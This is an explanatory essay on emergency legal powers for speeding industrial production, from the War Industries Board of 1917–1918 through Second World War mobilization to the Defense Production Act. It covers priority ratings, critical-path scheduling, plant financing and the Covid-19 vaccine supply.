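# Emergency legal powers for speeding industrial production, from the War Industries Board to the Defense Production Act

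## What emergency production powers do, and which delays they can remove

Emergency production powers are laws and orders that let a government direct industry when it needs arms, medicines or other goods sooner than ordinary buying would supply them. The United States created a system of these powers in 1917–1918, rebuilt it on a far larger scale in the Second World War, and wrote much of it into the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). The titles of the Act that survive cover priorities and allocations, financial aid to expand capacity, and general provisions. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony for the Congressional Research Service, traces how presidents have since used the Act for weapons and also after hurricanes, in a pandemic and during a shortage of infant formula. Britain and Germany used the same kinds of powers in the Second World War, and Russia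 has used them since 2022.

All these powers exist to save time. How much they save depends on which step is delaying the rest of a project, and a government can put great effort into speeding up a step that isn't delaying the project.

### The kinds of power

A priority rating is a mark on an order that requires the supplier to fill it before lower-rated or unrated orders. After the hurricanes of 2017, for example, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, using its authority to speed up housing construction and the repair of electrical systems. A firm that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers, which pass it on to theirs. A rating changes which customers a supplier serves first, but it does not increase how much the supplier can make.

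Allocation goes further by letting the government decide how much of a scarce material each user receives. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, describes how military staff rationed scarce inputs among American vaccine makers, and how the head of one supplier was in almost daily contact with "colonels and majors".

A limitation order restricts or forbids making a civilian product. In January 1942 Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, ordered American firms to stop making passenger cars and light trucks from 1 February, regardless of their contracts, according to *Halt in Manufacture*, a Press Association telegram of the time. Such an order frees materials, machines and workers for firms that make weapons. American factories then made no cars, commercial trucks or car parts until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to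 War*, a short history for teachers.

Governments can also compel owners to give up property in return for compensation. Requisition is the taking of goods, equipment or a plant. Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* records that the original DPA allowed the president to requisition equipment and supplies needed for defence production. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Condemnation is the taking of land through a court, and the US Army used it from 1942 to clear sites for the atomic bomb project.

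Direction of labour means ordering people into particular jobs. The German state did this in the Second World War, moving workers out of their usual trades and home towns into arms plants. *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) reports that one aircraft firm told its auditor such workers needed extensive training before they were of much use. The DPA's priority power does not cover direction of labour, because the statute expressly excludes employment contracts.

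A government can finance plants through loans, subsidies, government-bought equipment and purchase commitments (promises to buy future output). In October 2020 the US government agreed to pay Cytiva, a supplier to many vaccine makers, $32 million to expand its capacity for bioreactors, mixer bags and similar products. A government can also waive permits or review. In 2005 the US Secretary of Homeland Security waived environmental laws so that contractors could finish a border fence near San Diego. Some statutes also protect competing firms from antitrust law when they coordinate under voluntary agreements.

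### Four intervals between the emergency and full output

Legal lag is the time between the triggering event and a law or order taking effect. It can be short when a statute already exists. President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020, and in April the health department used the Defense Production Act to sign a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

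Administrative lag is the time between an order taking effect and a working system for directing firms being in place. Officials have to write the rules, staff the office that settles disputes and teach suppliers what a priority rating means. Bown notes that before the pandemic, most vaccine developers and their suppliers, and many health officials, barely knew the DPA's rules. Funding can also be slow. President Biden authorized DPA aid for making essential medicines in December 2023, and one award of about $17.5 million under that authority followed in October 2024.

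Build time runs from the decision to build a plant to its first output. Converting an existing plant is usually faster than building a new one, but it can still take months. In 2021 Merck, working under a rated contract, needed seven months to get a Pennsylvania plant bottling Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. A second Merck plant, in North Carolina, had to be refitted to make the vaccine's active substance and produced none that year.

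Ramp time is the time from first output to the planned rate of output, and much of it is spent learning. Budraß and colleagues found that three German firms spent an average of about 100,000 working hours on each Ju 88 bomber in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. A decree can supply more workers and machines, but workers gain practice only by building aircraft. Orders to switch products can set that learning back. The authorities moved Heinkel from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940 and then to a different bomber in 1942. Its output per worker fell each time, and Budraß and colleagues attribute this largely to the switches.

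### The critical path

The intervals overlap. A government can order machines while it is still buying land, and a firm can draw up plans before any law has passed. How much time a power saves therefore depends on which steps must finish before others can start. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, set out the standard method for working this out, which they had developed at the computer maker Remington Rand and the chemical company du Pont.

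Planners list every job in a project, how long it takes and which jobs must come before it. Waiting for a delivery or for authorization of funds counts as a job too, so a permit enters the calculation on the same terms as pouring concrete. Write *t(j)* for the earliest time at which the project can reach a given point *j*, and *y(i, j)* for the duration of a job that leads from an earlier point *i* to *j*. Then

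*t(j)* = the largest value of *t(i)* + *y(i, j)* among all the jobs that lead to *j*.

A job cannot start until every job it depends on has finished. Working backwards from the finish date gives the latest time at which the project can reach each point without running late. A job's float is the time available for it minus the time it needs. Jobs with no float are critical, and a delay to any of them delays the whole project. The critical path is the longest chain of jobs that must follow one another, and the project can finish earlier only if this chain is shortened.

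Suppose a government wants a new munitions plant. Buying the land takes 4 months, permits take another 12 and construction another 18, so the building is ready after 34 months. The government orders machine tools at the start, and they take 24 months. Once the building and tools are both ready, the plant needs 6 months of ramp-up, so it reaches full output after 40 months. The tools have 10 months of float, meaning they could arrive that much later without delaying full output. Using emergency powers to get them sooner would therefore not bring full output forward.

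| Measure (invented plant) | Building ready (month) | Tools ready (month) | Full output (month) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 24 | 40 | – |
| Waiver of permits | 22 | 24 | 30 | 10 |
| Waiver of permits and priority rating on tools | 22 | 15 | 28 | 12 |
| Priority rating on tools alone | 34 | 15 | 40 | 0 |
| Waiver that takes effect only in month 9 | 27 | 24 | 33 | 7 |

Waiving the permits removes 12 months of work but brings full output forward by only 10, because the building is now ready before the tools. A priority rating that cuts the wait for tools from 24 months to 15 then saves only 2 more months, because the building is again the last thing to be ready. Without the waiver, the rating would have saved nothing. Together the two measures save 12 months, but there is no unique way to divide that saving between them, because the amount attributed to each depends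 on which is counted first.

The last row adds the legal and administrative lags. If the waiver takes nine months to arrive, the developer has by then already spent five months on permits, and the saving drops to seven months. Faster tools would no longer help, so to get below 28 months the government would have to shorten the land purchase, the construction or the ramp-up.

Real projects have hundreds of steps, and people are poor at guessing which ones matter. In their first full test, on a $10 million chemical plant, Kelley and Walker found that only about 10 per cent of jobs were critical, and only 7 of 156 design and delivery items. The company's ordinary schedulers had missed three of those seven in their own list of critical deliveries. Kelley and Walker calculated that the project could finish two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for 1 per cent more in direct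 costs, if managers hurried the right jobs. The company did not run the project on these schedules, so the four-month saving is only a calculation. They thought a manager without such a calculation would launch an "across-the-board" crash programme at many times the price. Emergency powers applied to everything at once carry the same risk of needless expense.

As planners shorten a project, more of its jobs become critical. For this reason, *Best Practice 6*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, advises managers to watch near-critical paths. A shortage of workers can also lengthen the critical path. One du Pont schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20 per cent. Directing workers to a site could recover that sort of delay if they had the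 right trade.

An emergency power may also fail to cover the critical step in production. Under the health department's rules, a firm with a rated contract may not use the rating to buy production equipment unless the department specifically allows it. Pfizer's December 2020 rating covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. In February 2021, the Biden administration announced that it was extending the rating to the filling pumps and filtration units Pfizer needed to make its vaccine.

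### Why a rise in output does not show that an order caused it

Governments seldom use these powers without other measures. In the same months, they sign large contracts and advance money, and plants planned years earlier start production. If output then rises, the powers, the contracts, the advances or the new plants could explain the increase.

Germany's wartime arms boom shows how production gains can be credited to the wrong cause. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and his ministry's index of arms output more than tripled by July 1944. Admirers credited his reforms, which included reducing the number of weapon types, making firms share know-how, and setting fixed prices instead of paying firms their costs plus a percentage. Budraß and colleagues checked this account against the annual audits of seven firms that represented about half of German aircraft producers.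 Fixed-price contracts had been in use there since 1937. Output per worker, measured as value added, grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, but by only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943. The firms had also been adding plant and workers rapidly before Speer arrived. The index exaggerated the rise because his officials chose two weak months as its base and counted repaired aircraft and arms from occupied countries.

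The aviation ministry kept aircraft production largely out of Speer's direct control until 1944, yet aircraft output followed much the same curve as arms output in general. This seems to count against the view that his orders were the main cause, although he did set the wider framework in which the ministry worked. The three historians allow that aircraft may have been a special case among the arms industries, but they held to their view of aircraft production in a later article. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) argues that growth was much more continuous than the story of a sudden miracle suggests. The causes of American output in 1942–1943 are similarly hard to separate, because new controls and newly finished plants arrived together.

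The American vaccine campaign comes closer to a comparison, because Pfizer at first stayed outside the rating system. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, gave other leading developers contracts with both funding before approval and priority ratings. Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020, agreed to be paid only on delivery of authorized doses, and had no rating until 22 December. By the end of February 2021, according to estimates Bown uses, American plants had supplied 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's.

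Ratings seem to have helped little on those figures alone, but Moderna may have needed far more help than Pfizer, which owned its factories, because Moderna had never manufactured a commercial product. The ratings may also have slowed Pfizer. It had trouble obtaining inputs, perhaps because suppliers had to fill its rivals' orders first, and its chief executive asked for DPA assistance. If the ratings did slow Pfizer, comparing its rivals with it would overstate how much they helped vaccine supply as a whole.

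Bown concludes that the early investments, including those under rated contracts, were at least partly responsible for America's early lead in doses. Bown and Bollyky (2021) mention a press report that the DPA helped Pfizer obtain heavy machinery for its Michigan plant, but they think the rated contracts may have helped vaccine makers with only a limited number of inputs. But a rated vaccine order also forced the contract manufacturer Catalent to break its agreement to bottle Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, and nobody knows how many other contracts were broken for the same reason. Bown suspects that the ban on charging more for rated orders gave suppliers less reason to expand, which could have reduced output later.

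Better evidence would have to come from order books. A supplier's records can show the delivery date it promised before a rating arrived and the date it actually shipped. Comparing rated and unrated orders for the same part, from the same firm in the same months, would remove much of the effect of money and general demand, provided the analyst also counted the delay to orders that were pushed back. The buyer's project schedule would show whether the part was holding up the project, since delivering a part ten weeks earlier doesn't speed up a project that could have waited six months for it. Company accounts from several years before the order, like the German audits, would show how much growth earlier investment and learning were already producing.

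Withdrawing a rating could also show how much difference it made. In June 2021 the US government removed the ratings from vaccine orders for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, and FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines* reported that the effect might be small. This was a weak test because American regulators had authorized none of the three vaccines, so any slowdown would have had little effect on the country's supply of usable doses. Testing the effect on weapons production is harder, because the Defense Department places an estimated 300,000 rated orders a year and an analyst may struggle to find a comparable unrated military order.

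## The War Industries Board and American mobilization, 1917–1918

Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and the armistice followed 584 days later. During that time, the federal government built its first agency for directing industry, the War Industries Board. The Board had little power for its first seven months, until President Woodrow Wilson gave it a strong chairman and his full support. By then, 57 per cent of the 584 days had passed.

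### How the government assembled its authority

Some of the most important powers predated American entry into the war. The National Defense Act of June 1916 required manufacturers to give priority to government orders for military material, as Financial History (2017) notes. In August 1916 Congress created the Council of National Defense, a body of six cabinet secretaries. The statute directed the Council to oversee investigations and make recommendations (reproduced in Brock University's *Army 1916*, 1916), but the Council could not give orders to firms. According to Financial History, its committees began work in earnest only after the United States broke off relations with Germany in February 1917.

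Around the time the United States declared war, the Council set up a General Munitions Board to coordinate Army and Navy buying. This board too could only advise, and on 28 July Wilson replaced it with the War Industries Board. According to Benjamin Beede in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Secretary of War Newton Baker opposed the new Board because he thought existing departments could run the war effort, but it remained under his control. The first chairman, Frank Scott, resigned under the pressure of the job. *War Industries Board (WIB)* reports that the second, Daniel Willard, also resigned, complaining that the Board lacked power.

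The crisis came that winter, when freight cars jammed the eastern railroads, coal ran short, and loaded ships waited in port for fuel. Parts of the Army competed with the Navy, and with each other, for the same materials. Republicans in Congress pressed for a war cabinet, according to *Overman Act*, and Wilson responded by asking for wide powers of his own. Senator Lee Overman's bill to grant them reached the Senate on 7 February 1918. The House passed it by 294 votes to 2 on 14 May (Voteview, *65th Congress > House > Vote 147*, 1918), and it became law on 20 May, 102 days after reaching the Senate.

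Wilson didn't wait for it before making the financier Bernard Baruch chairman of the Board on 4 March 1918. The same day, he told the food administrator, Herbert Hoover, that he hoped the change would add to "the speed and efficiency of our action" (Wilson, 1918, *Woodrow Wilson to Herbert Hoover*).

| Step | Date | Days after declaration of war | Days before armistice |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Act | 3 June 1916 | −307 | 891 |
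| Council of National Defense | 29 August 1916 | −220 | 804 |
| General Munitions Board | about April 1917 | about 0 | about 580 |
| War Industries Board | 28 July 1917 | 113 | 471 |
| Railroad takeover | 28 December 1917 | 266 | 318 |
| Factory closures to save coal | 18 January 1918 | 287 | 297 |
| Baruch's appointment | 4 March 1918 | 332 | 252 |
| Overman Act | 20 May 1918 | 409 | 175 |

The law did not delay compulsory orders, because the government had already held the power to issue them for ten months when the war began. Most of the delay was administrative, because the government took 332 days to settle on one official to decide which orders came first.

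### What the Board could compel

Section 120 of the National Defense Act applied in war or when war was imminent. The president, acting through the head of a department, could order goods from any firm able to make them. The firm had to fill the order ahead of all other business, at a price the government judged reasonable. If it refused, the government could seize the plant, and those responsible faced up to three years in prison.

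Other laws gave emergency powers to the president and other agencies, and the two most drastic orders of the winter were issued under those laws, not by the Board. The law that created the Council also let the president take over transport systems in wartime. Wilson used it to seize the railroads, which he placed under his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo. The Lever Act of August 1917 covered food and fuel. Under it, the Fuel Administration ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days from 18 January 1918, and on the Mondays that followed, so that coal could reach homes and waiting ships.

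Historians disagree about how much Baruch himself could compel. EBSCO's *U.S. Mobilization for World War I* says he could requisition supplies and commandeer plants, because Wilson in effect gave him the authority Congress had granted in 1916. Beede describes a Board that relied more on executive orders than on statutes and worked largely through voluntary cooperation. These accounts can both be right, because Section 120 powers had to be exercised through heads of departments. Someone like Baker still had to issue a compulsory order, even when the Board had chosen the firm.

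The Overman Act let Wilson move duties, staff and records from one agency to another and set up a single agency for aircraft production (U.S. Congress, 1918). It gave him no new power over firms. Agencies could still spend money only on the purposes for which Congress had voted it, and they would recover their old functions when the Act expired. Wilson used the Act to separate the Board from the Council. It helped by removing rivals and doubts about who was in charge, but when it became law only 175 days of the war remained.

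### Priority classes and negotiated prices

By the summer of 1918 the Board was sorting orders into five classes. Class AA covered emergency war work, and class A covered all other war work. Class B was for orders that served the public interest but were not directly military, and classes C and D covered the rest. Numbers ranked orders within a class, so a supplier filled A-1 before A-2. The Board also ranked whole industries and plants for access to coal and rail cars. A text reproduced by All-in-One High School describes the priority list as the key to facilities, materials, fuel, transport, labour and capital.

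The Board could thus punish a firm without going to court, by cutting off the materials it needed for its other products. That threat worked less well against large industries. Baruch had to negotiate with the steel and motor companies, whereas in January 1942 Donald Nelson ordered car companies to stop making cars.

The ratings also had gaps. The armed forces kept setting their own procurement priorities, and the railroads stayed outside the Board's control. In *William G. McAdoo to Woodrow Wilson*, McAdoo accepted a committee that would rank deliveries between departments but refused one that would rank shipments, "because that is the power to operate the railroads themselves". He had reason to be wary, since in late 1917 officials had put priority tags on so much freight that a tag no longer showed which car should move first.

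The government negotiated prices with industry. In *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*, Wilson asked the Board only for "advice" to government buyers on what to pay. A separate Price Fixing Committee met representatives of each industry, reviewed the Federal Trade Commission's figures on its costs, and agreed on a maximum price with them. The committee generally set that price high enough to keep high-cost mines and mills working, which left efficient producers with large profits. Copper producers, for example, agreed to 23.5 cents a pound in September 1917 and obtained 26 cents the following July.

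### What reached the front

Ayres (1919), in *The War with Germany*, compiled the Army's official figures. They show that American troops fought mainly with French and British equipment.

| US forces in France, to 11 November 1918 | Total | American-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces received | 3,499 | 477 | 14% |
| Artillery rounds fired, including training | 8,116,000 | 208,327 | 3% |
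| Combat aircraft sent to the forward zone | 2,698 | 667 | 25% |

The Army's first plans, for 42 divisions, called for about 3,200 three-inch field guns, including reserves, but it owned 544. American plants finished 1,642 artillery pieces of all kinds for the Army before the armistice, but only 130 American-made guns saw battle. The plants also finished 64 light tanks, while the Americans in France fought in 227 French ones.

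The aircraft programme of 1917 called for more than 20,000 planes. American factories made only one combat type in quantity, the De Havilland-4. It first flew at the front on 10 August 1918, 491 days after the declaration of war. By the armistice, factories had completed 3,227, of which 1,885 had been shipped to France and 667 had gone on to the front.

These counts understate what the factories achieved, partly because the Allies had agreed to a division of labour. Britain and France proposed in late 1917 that their gun factories equip every American division arriving in 1918, while American industry concentrated on propellants and high explosives (the terms are printed in Crowell's *America's Munitions 1917-1918*, 1919). American industry did so, and Ayres puts its wartime output of smokeless powder at 632 million pounds, almost exactly the combined output of Britain and France.

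Shipping priorities also delayed weapons. After the German offensive of March 1918, the Allies urgently requested infantry, and the Americans filled their transports with men and left guns and vehicles for later. In July they carried 306,000 soldiers across the Atlantic, more than three times the number planned six months earlier. General Pershing, the American commander in France, deliberately kept Browning machine guns and automatic rifles out of battle until September, although they were in production by April 1918. He feared the Germans would capture one and copy it before he had enough to equip several divisions.

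### Hog Island and Old Hickory

The government got merchant ships most quickly by requisitioning them. In August 1917 it took over some 400 steel vessels that private yards were already building. To get many more it needed new yards, and the largest was Hog Island, on marshland beside the Delaware River near Philadelphia. The government signed the contract in September 1917. Workers laid the first keel in February 1918 and launched the first ship in August, but the yard did not deliver it until 3 December, three weeks after the armistice. Hog Island eventually built 122 ships.

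Old Hickory, a smokeless powder works near Nashville, began production much faster than the Hog Island shipyard. The chemical company du Pont broke ground on 8 March 1918 and made its first powder on 2 July, 116 days later. Du Pont had been expanding its powder plants for Allied customers since 1914, so it had the designs and the experienced staff. It also built the works as parallel production lines, so the first could start while crews were still building the others. The builders at Hog Island had to drain and equip the site through a hard winter and train a new workforce. They also had to wait for parts from steel shops across the country, and a ship could not sail until it had every part.

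The figure of 116 days excludes the contract dispute that preceded construction. In October 1917 Army ordnance officers agreed terms with du Pont for a huge powder plant, but Baker halted the deal because he thought the company's fee was too high. The two sides did not settle terms for Old Hickory until early 1918. The dispute lasted almost as long as construction and directly delayed the plant. Because Baker had ample authority and used it to stop the contract, the delay should not be blamed on a lack of government power over industry.

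### Weak authority, or too little time?

Many contemporaries blamed poor organization. David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, called it "one of the inexplicable paradoxes of history" that such an industrial nation had failed to produce the machinery of war in 18 months. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, quotes the remark and judges the mobilization inept. But Lloyd George's surprise is a little hard to believe, because he had taken some part in the conferences at which the Allies offered to supply the guns.

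Gun production provides better evidence for this view. According to Ayres, the Army did not manage to match the output of different gun components until about the end of the war. After the armistice, deliveries of a single component allowed workers to complete hundreds of guns whose other parts were ready. A board that controlled component orders from the start might have noticed the imbalance and moved machines or materials to the component in short supply.

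Crowell and Ayres both emphasize the time needed to expand production. In April 1917 the Ordnance Department had 97 officers and needed 11,000. Only 10 of the 97 had experience designing artillery. About 20 American firms were then making important ordnance for the Allies; by the armistice, nearly 8,000 plants were working on ordnance contracts. The Army adopted French guns, but the French drawings used metric measurements and left small details to the skill of the workman. Engineers spent weeks or months on some designs, adding the exact tolerances that American mass production required. A priority rating could not have shortened that work. Output was still rising steeply when the war ended, and the total number of light tanks produced grew from 64 at the armistice to 778 by the end of March 1919.

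Both men worked for the War Department and had a record to defend. Ayres's one outside comparison is with Britain, which in its first 20 months at war made more light artillery than the United States did, but fewer heavy guns and fewer shells. Britain had created a powerful Ministry of Munitions within its first year, so its lead should have been clearer if central authority were decisive. The comparison is a weak test, because American firms had already spent more than two years learning from Allied orders.

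Earlier authority would probably have brought some weapons forward, but by far less than the 332 days that passed before Baruch's appointment, because design work and plant construction went ahead without him. No one could have ranked orders sensibly in the summer of 1917 because, as Crowell admits, the United States had no definite schedule for its army in France until that autumn or early winter. Better coordination would most plausibly have helped with gun components and the powder contract. Nineteen months seems to have been too short for aircraft and tanks under any arrangement.

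### What the interwar planners took from it

The Board closed soon after the armistice and left no standing organization. Congress responded with the National Defense Act of 1920, which, as Gropman describes, made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning industrial mobilization. A Planning Branch followed in 1921, a joint Army and Navy Munitions Board in 1922 and an Army Industrial College in 1924. By 1940 the planners had surveyed 30,000 firms that could supply 70,000 different items.

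The main lesson interwar planners drew was that a single agency should take charge of mobilization at once. Successive plans from 1924 to 1939 provided for such an agency, and the 1936 version gave its head powers like those Baruch had held in 1918. But the planners tied their plans to "M-Day", the first day of mobilization, which they assumed would coincide with a declaration of war. They did not provide for a gradual build-up, and the 1930 plan and its successors did not allow for arming allies, although Allied orders had trained American industry before 1917.

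They also wanted officers to run the system, at least at first. Baruch objected that civilians should control it and that the 1936 plan neglected civilian needs. Hugh Johnson, who had represented the Army on the War Industries Board, mocked the Industrial College's instructors, "most of whom never even ran a peanut stand". President Franklin Roosevelt did not use the 1939 plan, which was 18 pages long plus annexes, because he was unwilling to give the military so much control over the economy.

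A new agency could shorten the administrative lag but could do little about build time. In 1936 the Army's supply staff estimated that it could feed, shelter and transport the forces raised in the first 30 days of a war reasonably well. It also expected to find most of their equipment, but not their airplanes, tanks or anti-aircraft guns.

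## Building and converting American war plants, 1939–1942

The United States began expanding its arms plants about two years before it entered the Second World War. British and French buyers paid for much of the early growth. From the summer of 1940 the federal government financed a far larger expansion, and by the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the government already held most of the legal powers it would use during the war. Mobilization came in stages, rather than all at once on the single M-Day that interwar planners had expected. At first the main obstacle was that companies did not want to own factories that might become worthless in peacetime.

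### Powers before and after Pearl Harbor

Congress passed the first priority statute on 28 June 1940, six days after France signed an armistice with Germany. It allowed the president to put Army and Navy orders ahead of other business. An amendment of May 1941 extended this to orders for allied governments and let the president allocate scarce materials.

The Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940 started the military draft. Its section 9 also renewed the government's powers under the 1916 law to issue compulsory orders and seize plants.

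| Measure | In force | Distance from Pearl Harbor | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority statute | 28 June 1940 | 17 months before | Precedence for military orders |
| Defense Plant Corporation | 22 August 1940 | 15 months before | Government-built plants for lease |
| Section 9 of the draft law | 16 September 1940 | 15 months before | Compulsory orders and plant seizure |
| Second Revenue Act | 8 October 1940 | 14 months before | Five-year tax write-offs |
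| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | 11 months before | An agency to speed and coordinate production |
| Amended priority statute | 31 May 1941 | 6 months before | Allocation, and priority for allies' orders |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | late August 1941 | 3 months before | Division of materials among military, allied and civilian users |
| War Production Board | 16 January 1942 | 40 days after | One chairman with authority over the whole system |
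| Second War Powers Act | 27 March 1942 | 110 days after | Criminal penalties and wider powers to take property |

The Second War Powers Act strengthened the existing system by making it a crime to break a priority or allocation order and by letting the government take possession of condemned land quickly.

In November 1941, the month before the United States entered the war, 97.5 per cent of allocable copper went to orders with priority ratings of A-1 to A-10, according to the Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942). These ratings covered military orders and goods that arms production depended on, such as machine tools. By then, demand for some materials had grown so much that ratings alone could not control who received them, so officials were already assigning fixed amounts to particular uses. They later developed this method into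 the Controlled Materials Plan.

### From an advisory commission to a single chairman

In May 1940 President Roosevelt revived the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense under a 1916 statute, so he did not have to ask Congress for a new agency. Its seven members could only advise. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, oversaw industrial production. He then led the Office of Production Management with the union leader Sidney Hillman, and in August 1941 Roosevelt placed the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board above that office.

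The War Production Board replaced both bodies in January 1942. Roosevelt gave its powers to the chairman, Donald Nelson, and the other members only advised him. Nelson was appointed 40 days after Pearl Harbor, much sooner than Baruch, who was appointed 332 days after the United States entered the First World War. But Nelson could not settle every dispute between the war agencies, so in May 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes to settle them.

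*Coordinating the War Agencies*, part of an official history, defends this gradual approach, arguing that highly centralized control was neither essential nor possible before Pearl Harbor. Gropman, however, believes a better-run effort could have produced more weapons sooner. He notes that nearly four years passed between the creation of the first federal body to study mobilization, in August 1939, and the creation of the last supervisory agency.

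A dispute over tax certificates supports Gropman on at least one point. By the middle of 1941 the Advisory Commission had little else to do, but the law still required it to approve the certificates that firms needed for tax relief on new plants. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944), a study for the War Production Board, describes an alarming backlog. In May 1941 a government lawyer proposed removing the Commission from the process, but Congress did not do so until 30 October. The number of plants this delayed is unknown, and firms could start building before they had the certificate.

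### What British and French orders built

*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, calls foreign demand the most important single stimulus to the aircraft industry's early growth. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war in September 1939. Congress lifered its embargo on arms sales to countries at war that November, and orders then grew quickly. After France fell, Britain took over the French contracts. By the end of September 1940, it planned to buy 25,000 engines and more than 14,000 planes.

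By February 1941 the two governments had also committed $123 million to extending American aircraft plants and speeding up production. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. Foreign money had paid for 6.3 million square feet at the ten principal manufacturers, roughly two-fifths of the growth.

In February 1941, while Congress was debating whether to supply Britain with weapons under Lend-Lease, Secretary of War Henry Stimson said that without foreign orders the country would have had "only a small fraction" of its aircraft plants. The floor-space figures suggest that he exaggerated. The case is stronger for engines, which Air Corps officers expected to be the main bottleneck. Foreign orders roughly quadrupled engine capacity, mostly before the large American programme of June 1940. *The Army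 Air Forces in World War II* estimates that British and French money brought peak aircraft production forward by as much as a year. That estimate is a judgement, but if it is right, the money saved more time than historians can credit to any single priority order.

### Why aircraft contracts stalled in the summer of 1940

Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes on 16 May 1940, and Congress soon voted $400 million to buy 4,000 of them. Seven weeks after the vote, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 planes.

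Profits and taxes caused the delay. On 28 June Congress reduced the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 per cent of cost to 8 per cent, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also objected to having to spread the tax deduction for a new plant over its expected life, which they put at 16 to 20 years. If the emergency ended after three years, a company would own an empty plant and would have deducted little of its cost. Time's *War Front State of Rearmament* reported that investors remembered the Hog Island shipyard, which was useless within a few years of the First World War. The Treasury had paid for Hog Island, but shareholders would bear the loss on the new plants.

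The Second Revenue Act became law on 8 October 1940, 97 days after officials first considered the proposal on 3 July. It replaced the limit on profits with a tax on excess profits. It also let a firm deduct the cost of a defence plant over five years, or less if the emergency ended sooner. For a $10 million plant, this raised the annual deduction from about $500,000 to $2 million.

To qualify, a firm needed a certificate of necessity, which stated that the defence programme required the plant. If the government was buying the plant's output, the firm also had to show that the price did not already repay the cost of construction, or that the government's interest in the plant was protected. This was meant to stop the public paying twice for the same factory. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee later said that the certificate of non-reimbursement had caused the most difficulty. In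 February 1942 Congress abolished these extra requirements with effect from 1940.

At the end of July the largest manufacturers agreed to begin expanding, and on 15 August the War Department authorized them to buy tools, jigs and materials while lawyers were still arguing over the unsigned contracts. This equipment cost more than the buildings, and because manufacturers could order it early, production was probably delayed less than the contracts were.

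Compulsion played almost no part in ending the dispute. Section 9 became law only three weeks before the tax bill, and the administration had by then sided with the manufacturers on taxes. Gropman quotes Stimson's reasoning that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". Some manufacturers still preferred their British contracts after the law passed.

### Who paid for the plants

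In the summer of 1940, officials assumed that private investors would finance most of the new capacity. As Allen shows, they spent months devising a contract that banks would accept. Under this Emergency Plant Facilities contract, a company borrowed the money and built the plant, and the government repaid the cost in no more than five annual instalments. The government then took ownership unless the company chose to buy the plant. Many firms and banks still found the contract too risky.

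The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's lending agency, created the Defense Plant Corporation on 22 August 1940 under a law passed that June. This subsidiary offered a simpler arrangement. It paid for a plant and its machinery, kept ownership, and leased them to a private company, which ran the plant with its own managers and engineers. The public bore the risk that nobody would want the factory after the war.

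The method also allowed work to begin before Congress had voted the whole cost. Henderson, in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*, explains that in about 70 per cent of cases the sponsoring agency, such as the War Department, repaid a fixed percentage immediately and promised to pay the rest later if Congress appropriated the money. Henderson was the RFC's chairman and wrote with evident pride, but he gives detailed figures. The Defense Plant Corporation had authorized $8.97 billion of projects by the end of 1945. Across the whole RFC group, machinery and equipment took $6.2 billion and construction $3.4 billion.

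The RFC also ordered machine tools before their eventual users had contracts. It placed firm orders with toolmakers, and when a manufacturer bought one of the tools, the RFC's obligation for that tool ended. These commitments reached about $1.9 billion, but the RFC had to take less than $3 million of tools itself. Factories could wait many months for tools, and the RFC's orders let toolmakers start earlier at little cost to the government. This worked because war orders kept growing. The same commitments would have been expensive if peace had come in 1941.

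Federal agencies authorized more than $18 billion of industrial plant, about half of it through the RFC. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts total investment in American manufacturing facilities between 1940 and 1945 at $25 billion. That would make the public share about 72 per cent, though this may be too high because agencies did not spend everything they authorized. The government paid for 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

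By the end of the war the Defense Plant Corporation owned 10 to 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity, according to American Affairs. Its plants accounted for 96 per cent of synthetic rubber production and 90 per cent of magnesium, compared with 58 per cent of aluminium smelting and refining. Private owners were evidently least willing to invest where peacetime demand was small or uncertain.

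Public money also gave the War Department some control over where plants were built. The Department wanted new plants at least 200 miles from the borders, but manufacturers preferred to stay near their workers and suppliers. "We can't move Detroit," Knudsen told General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. The Department could put plants in places such as Tulsa and Omaha only to the extent that the government paid for them.

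### Car makers and the bomber programme

The car companies had experience of mass production, which the aircraft firms lacked. Until 1940, however, the aircraft firms opposed giving car companies even small trial contracts because they feared new competitors, and the War Department deferred to them.

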